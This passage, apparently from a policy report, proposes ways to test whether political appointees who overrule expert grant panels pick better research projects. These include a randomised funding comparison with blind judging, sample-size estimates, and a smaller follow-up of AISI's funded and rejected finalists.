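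An agency could test whether appointees choose better projects than expert panels by recording every panel recommendation, every appointee's decision and the reason for any difference. It would also fund a random selection of the grants that appointees had rejected against the panel's advice. After five years, judges would compare those projects with the ones appointees had chosen in their place, without knowing which were which. They would rate the quality of the research and how well it served the stated priorities, because supporters of letting appointees overrule panels care about both.

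Only a large agency could make this comparison, because it would need about as many grants as a trial of review methods, around 220 on each side. If appointees overruled panels on 5% of recommended grants, the agency would need 4,400 recommendations to find 220 disagreements, and more if it funded only some of the rejected projects. The comparison would also miss any good proposals that researchers never wrote because they expected an appointee to turn them down.

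AISI could run a smaller check on its own decisions by following the 41 finalists it rejected as well as the 60 it funded. With so few projects, it could reliably detect only a gap in results of about 16 percentile points or more. The rejected teams also had less money, so a gap would not by itself show that AISI had picked the better proposals. But AISI could learn which rejected projects found money elsewhere and ask independent experts whether any of those projects had changed how developers build or test their models.
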